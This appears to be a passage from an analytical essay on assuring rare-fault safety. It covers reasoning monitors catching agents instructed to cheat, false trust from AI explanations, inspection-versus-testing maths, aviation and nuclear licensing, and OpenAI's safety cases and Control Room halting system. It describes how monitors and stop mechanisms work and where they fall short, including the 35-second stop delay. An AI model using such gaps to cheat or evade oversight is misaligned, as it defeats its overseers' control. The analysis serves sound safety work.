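A monitor that caught every case detectable without the agent's reasoning, and no others, would still have a detection rate of 77%, even though reading the reasoning had added nothing. In a controlled stress test, detection collapsed on the cases that depended on reasoning, while the overall rate fell much less. Stricter instructions to the monitor helped little. Evidence from outside the agent's own record helped more, so outcome testing may catch some of the cases that inspection misses.

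The collapse was a laboratory result, and when Shiromani and Richter ran live agents and told them to cheat, a monitor calibrated on each model's honest work caught nearly all of the cheating. But a company needs a monitor that reads reasoning only for the 23%, and the two researchers want developers to publish accuracy on those cases separately. If a company reports only the overall rate, that rate could be high mainly because the monitor catches cheating the company would have caught without it.

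### Explanations and misplaced trust

A convincing explanation can also make people accept a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. The experiment varied what they saw alongside each answer and measured false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

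People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 64.5% of its answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong, which is about 27 wrong answers accepted for every 100 seen. People who saw a summary of the reasoning did no better. They accepted 58.5% of the answers, and 43.6% of those were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest among people who saw the points for and against the answer. These percentages depend on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so they do not predict how often people would be misled in ordinary use. The comparison between the groups is more informative, and it supports showing people reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to believe it.

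One possible cause is that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with this result, in which people handled the model's wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper suggests making users stop and answer a question, such as why the recommendation might be wrong.

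People can tell to some extent whether an AI is right, though. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's. They switched to the AI's choice 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, which is still a high rate of switching to a wrong answer.

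## When is an inspection worth more than further tests?

An inspection that misses many faults can still be worth more than a large number of extra tests. In an invented example, a company's system has a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic fault. The fault, if present, causes a failure on average once in a million runs. The company can afford either 100,000 more test runs or one inspection with a 50% chance of finding the fault if it is there.

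Suppose the company picks one of these checks and it turns up nothing. If θ was the chance of a fault beforehand, and m is the chance that a faulty system would pass the check, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the fault is there after all:

P(fault, given a clean result) = θm / (θm + 1 − θ)

A faulty system has a 90.5% chance of completing 100,000 test runs without a failure, so a clean set of tests lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 9.1%. A faulty system has a 50% chance of passing the inspection, so a clean inspection lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5.3%.

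The better check is the one that a faulty system is less likely to pass. If the fault causes a failure at a rate of q per run, a faulty system passes N tests with probability (1 − q)^N, which is very close to e^(−qN) when q is small. It passes an inspection with probability 1 − d, where d is the inspector's chance of finding the fault. The inspection therefore beats N further tests when

d > 1 − e^(−qN)

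This rule does not depend on the starting probability θ, so people who disagree about how likely the fault is can still agree on which check to run. In the example, the inspection is worth more than further tests if its chance of detecting the fault is above 9.5%. The company would need about 693,000 test runs to match an inspection that finds the fault half the time.

### When testing wins

The answer depends heavily on how often the fault causes a failure. The table keeps the 10% starting chance and the 100,000 runs.

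| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance of a fault after 100,000 clean runs | Detection chance above which an inspection is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 0.0005% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.9% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.9% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | just under 10% | 0.01% |

Tests almost always find the fault in the first row, and no realistic inspection could do better. In the last row, 100,000 tests would almost certainly miss the fault, and it would take 693 million to match an inspection with a 50% chance of finding it.

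Testing is more attractive when simulation is cheap. Ten million simulated runs would almost certainly find the one-in-a-million fault, and so would 100,000 runs aimed at situations that make the failure 100 times more common. But this works only if the simulator can trigger the fault. If there is only a 60% chance that it includes the right conditions, adding runs cannot raise the chance of finding the fault above 60%. Tests of the pneumonia models had no chance of exposing the problem with the asthma rule, because they did not include the right conditions.

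Further tests are also worth more when nobody can understand much of the system. An inspector with a 5% chance of finding the fault is worth only about 51,000 test runs.

Most faults are also too rare and too mild to be worth an inspector's time. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) cites a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. The programs contained many thousands of such faults and were still acceptably reliable. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, and those are the ones worth fixing for ordinary reliability, whereas an inspector may spend weeks on faults that no user would ever encounter. Inspection is worth more than further testing only when a failure would do enough harm to matter despite being rare.

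### False alarms and cost

The inspector in the example never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that 20% of sound systems also fail the inspection. A clean result then leaves a 6.5% chance of a fault instead of 5.3%, and nearly four alarms in five are false. If f is the false-alarm rate, the inspection beats N tests when

d > 1 − (1 − f)e^(−qN)

which raises the required detection chance from 9.5% to about 28%. If engineers can investigate each alarm and reliably clear the false ones, false alarms cost time but do not make a clean result less informative.

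Real monitors can have false-alarm rates this high. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, the detection rate was 52% and the false-alarm rate was 35%. At those rates, a clean result is as informative as one from an inspector who finds 26% of faults and raises no false alarms. It would be worth about 300,000 runs in the example, but only if monitors did equally well on catastrophic faults, and nobody has measured whether they do.

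The same calculation can include costs. Suppose the fault would cause $100 million of harm after release, the inspection costs $1 million, and each false alarm causes a $2 million delay.

- Harm avoided by the inspection: 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 million = $5 million
- Cost of false alarms: 0.9 × 0.2 × $2 million = $0.36 million
- Average gain after paying for the inspection: about $3.6 million

The 100,000 tests would avoid only about $0.95 million of harm on average, so at $10 each, or $1 million in total, they would lose the company money. At 10 cents each, the same $1 million would buy 10 million tests, which would almost certainly find the fault and save far more than the inspection would. The inspection is worthwhile only if the fault would do at least about $27 million of harm.

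Few companies publish what inspection costs them, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a company in the example spent a fifth more on test runs instead, the extra 20,000 runs would have a 2% chance of finding the fault.

### Faults nobody has imagined

The least certain of these numbers is d. A company can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the inspectors find, but it can plant only faults that someone has thought of. Suppose inspectors find 80% of the planted faults and would find 10% of those nobody has thought of. Nobody knows what proportion of dangerous faults belong to the second group, but d is 45% if half of them do and 17% if nine tenths do.

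Random tests that resemble real use have an advantage here because the tester does not need to imagine the fault. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the combined rate of all failures that could occur under the test conditions, whatever their cause. But 100,000 runs without a failure give a bound of only about one in 33,000.

Uncertainty about d also makes a second inspection less useful. Suppose the inspectors' method is equally likely to be good, finding the fault 90% of the time, or poor, finding it 10% of the time. On average it finds the fault half the time, and one clean inspection still leaves a 5.3% chance of a fault. If two inspections each had an independent 50% chance of finding the fault, a second clean result would lower this to 2.7%. Using the same uncertain method twice lowers it only to 4.4%, because if there is a fault and the method missed it once, the method is probably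 the poor one. A different kind of evidence should therefore help more than a repeat of the same kind.

### Combining tests with a proof

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) calculates how much confidence a second kind of evidence adds. Its example is software for a safety system that must fail less than once per 1,000 times it has to act. One line of argument, or "leg", is that the software passed 4,602 tests. The other is a proof that the software meets its specification.

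Each leg depends on an assumption that may be false. Testing depends on the test oracle, the means of deciding whether the software responded correctly, being right, and the proof depends on the specification being right. Under one plausible set of beliefs, an assessor who sees only the tests or only the proof has a 12% doubt that the software is good enough. Seeing both reduces that doubt to 4.5%, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.

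The doubts overlap because the same people may write the specification and the oracle from the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Wright also worked through a simpler case, in which the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and the proof never goes wrong if the specification is right. After the same clean tests and successful proof, the assessor's final doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times higher, if the oracle is always wrong when the specification is.

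More tests cannot correct for a wrong oracle, because in the model such an oracle passes every test. Littlewood and Wright ask whether a fixed budget is better spent on a larger test or split between testing and proof, but their model gives no general answer. British defense standards have recommended arguments with two legs, but Littlewood objects that the standards offer no guidance on how much confidence the second leg adds.

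Adding a successful proof to clean tests can make an assessor less confident. In one of their examples, about 10,000 clean tests raise confidence in the software from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof by itself raises it to 96.6%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone. The assessor thinks software is almost never perfect, and so expects it to pass a proof against a correct specification only about 1% of the time. In the model, software always passes a proof against a wrong specification. A successful proof therefore suggests that the specification may be wrong, in which case the oracle probably is too, and the clean tests lose much of their value.

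Littlewood and Wright chose these numbers by searching for a surprising result, and do not know whether real experts hold such beliefs. The overlap between the two doubts is the more practical problem. Ariane 5's reviews and tests both left out the new rocket's flight path, so passing both was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

### What aviation and nuclear regulators demand

Aviation has a target for how rarely critical systems should fail, but it approves software largely by how it was developed. Littlewood explains that the target of one failure in a billion hours comes from a goal for the whole aircraft. If that goal is one failure in 10 million hours, and the aircraft has about 100 critical systems, each system may fail only once in a billion hours. No practical test can demonstrate that, so manufacturers instead show that they followed a standard called DO-178, now in its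 third revision. It grades software by how much harm a failure could do. The highest grade requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code, have independent people check much of the work, and run tests that exercise each condition in every decision the program makes.

Littlewood objects that nothing in the standard connects these activities to a failure rate, or to how confident anyone should be in one. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly describe the assumption behind such standards, that stricter requirements produce software less prone to critical failures. They cite earlier work that questioned this assumption and proposed relying on direct evidence about the software instead. Such standards also mostly check software against its requirements, which can themselves be flawed, as they were with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

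The safety record of airliner software is better than these criticisms suggest. Littlewood notes that highly computerized airliners seem safer than earlier generations, and that Airbus attributes none of the A320's early accidents directly to software. But regulators learned this only after millions of passengers had flown. A good record for past software also does not show that the next program will be as good, even if its makers follow the same process.

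Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England that opened in 1995, had a much less demanding target for its software. Its protection system has to shut the reactor down in an emergency, and was allowed to fail in no more than one in 10 million emergencies. Engineers divided the job between a main system that runs on software and a hardwired backup.

| | Main system (software) | Backup (hardwired) | Both fail |
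|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| What regulators accepted | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The case for the software combined test results with evidence about how its makers had built it and an extensive analysis of the code. Regulators weren't confident enough to accept the figure of one failure in 10,000. They licensed the station after deciding that the backup was ten times better than they had thought. The licensing was very expensive. By 2007, nobody had reported a software failure in operation.

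By the rule of three, about 3,000 tests without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 1,000, so testing could provide much of the evidence needed at Sizewell, though not for flight controls. But the final figure in each row of the table comes from multiplying the two systems' failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently. That assumption is more believable for software and hardwired circuits than for two programs, though the software and the circuits could still share the same mistake about how the reactor behaves.

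Littlewood also thinks the regulators' reasoning hid some doubt. They seem to have had some confidence in a failure rate of one in 10,000, but not enough, so they claimed one in 1,000 and treated that as certain. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that a system fails one time in 1,000, but there is a 10% chance it fails one time in 10. Its average failure rate is then about one in 92, nearly eleven times worse than the figure the regulator accepted.

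### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

Both aims concern outcomes, but the first is also close to a standard of conduct. Under British law, driving is careless when it falls below what a competent and careful driver would do, even if nobody gets hurt. A car that drove past children getting off a bus could fail such a standard without appearing in crash statistics.

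The standard is stricter than matching the average human driver, because that average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted. Popov and colleagues expect that manufacturers will in practice have to do better than good drivers. The standard is also hard to measure, because nobody publishes crash rates for careful and competent drivers as a group. In 2023, the House of Commons Transport Committee called the government's proposed version too weak and too vague. Neither aim gives an assessor a way to weigh fewer everyday crashes against a small chance that thousands of vehicles fail together.

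### Safety cases for AI training

AI developers have begun to borrow from these industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models before continuing it. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, like the one Waymo prepares before each software release. It accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

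卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI's review of a training run should work. The safety case covers how developers train the model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

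The dissenting report addresses a known weakness of safety cases: their writers may be looking for reasons to approve the system. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

A dissenter at OpenAI is still an employee, and may share the training team's beliefs about what the model could do. In Littlewood and Wright's terms, the report adds a second leg whose assumptions may overlap with those of the first. The listed requirements are also about process and set no target failure rate like those for aircraft or reactors. That may be reasonable for now, since nobody could demonstrate such a rate for a leading model, but it leaves senior leaders to decide how much remaining doubt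 is acceptable.

### Limiting the harm

A company can also reduce the damage a fault would do, even if nobody finds the fault. Srivastava and Sah calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm and the size of the loss, so halving any one of these halves the expected loss. The company should therefore spend its next dollar on whichever is cheapest to halve. Limiting harm is particularly useful against faults nobody has imagined, which inspectors are least likely to find.

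One such limit is staged release, in which a company gives new software to a few users or machines before the rest. If a company first installs an update on 1% of a fleet of 3,000 cars, a fault that makes every updated car fail at once will affect 30 cars instead of 3,000. If harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, this reduces the harm by a factor of 10,000.

But a small first stage is a poor test for rare faults. Waymo's school-bus fault led to about one citation every 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had begun with 1% of its fleet, those cars would have driven about 20,000 miles a week, and the first citation would have taken about 75 weeks on average. A company that waited only a month would probably have seen no citations and installed the faulty software on the rest of its fleet.

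OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, closer monitoring when staff begin using a model, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment after public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models have no internet connection during training, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

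Caps work in a similar way, whether they limit spending, speed or the number of files an agent may delete. They also prevent some useful work, since a trading limit low enough to stop a runaway program may block a large customer's legitimate order. And something that the fault does not affect has to enforce the cap. Waymo had not cleared its car to use the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, but the same software that was supposed to keep the car off the freeway sent it there.

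If a fault gets past these limits, someone has to be able to stop the system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until it is working again. At Knight Capital, by contrast, orders kept going out when nothing was enforcing the $2 million limit.

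Stopping quickly helps most when harm builds up over time. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes of trading. If the losses had grown at a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million, and stopping after 35 seconds to about $6 million. That assumes someone noticed the problem immediately, which nobody at Knight did. An agent can delete a database in less than 35 seconds, so a backup copy would be more useful than a stop button.

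Some systems also have no safe way to stop. An airliner's flight controls have to keep working until the plane lands, which is one reason their target is so much harder to meet. A reactor's protection system does its job by shutting the reactor down, and a robotaxi can usually pull over, though Cruise's car did harm by trying to.
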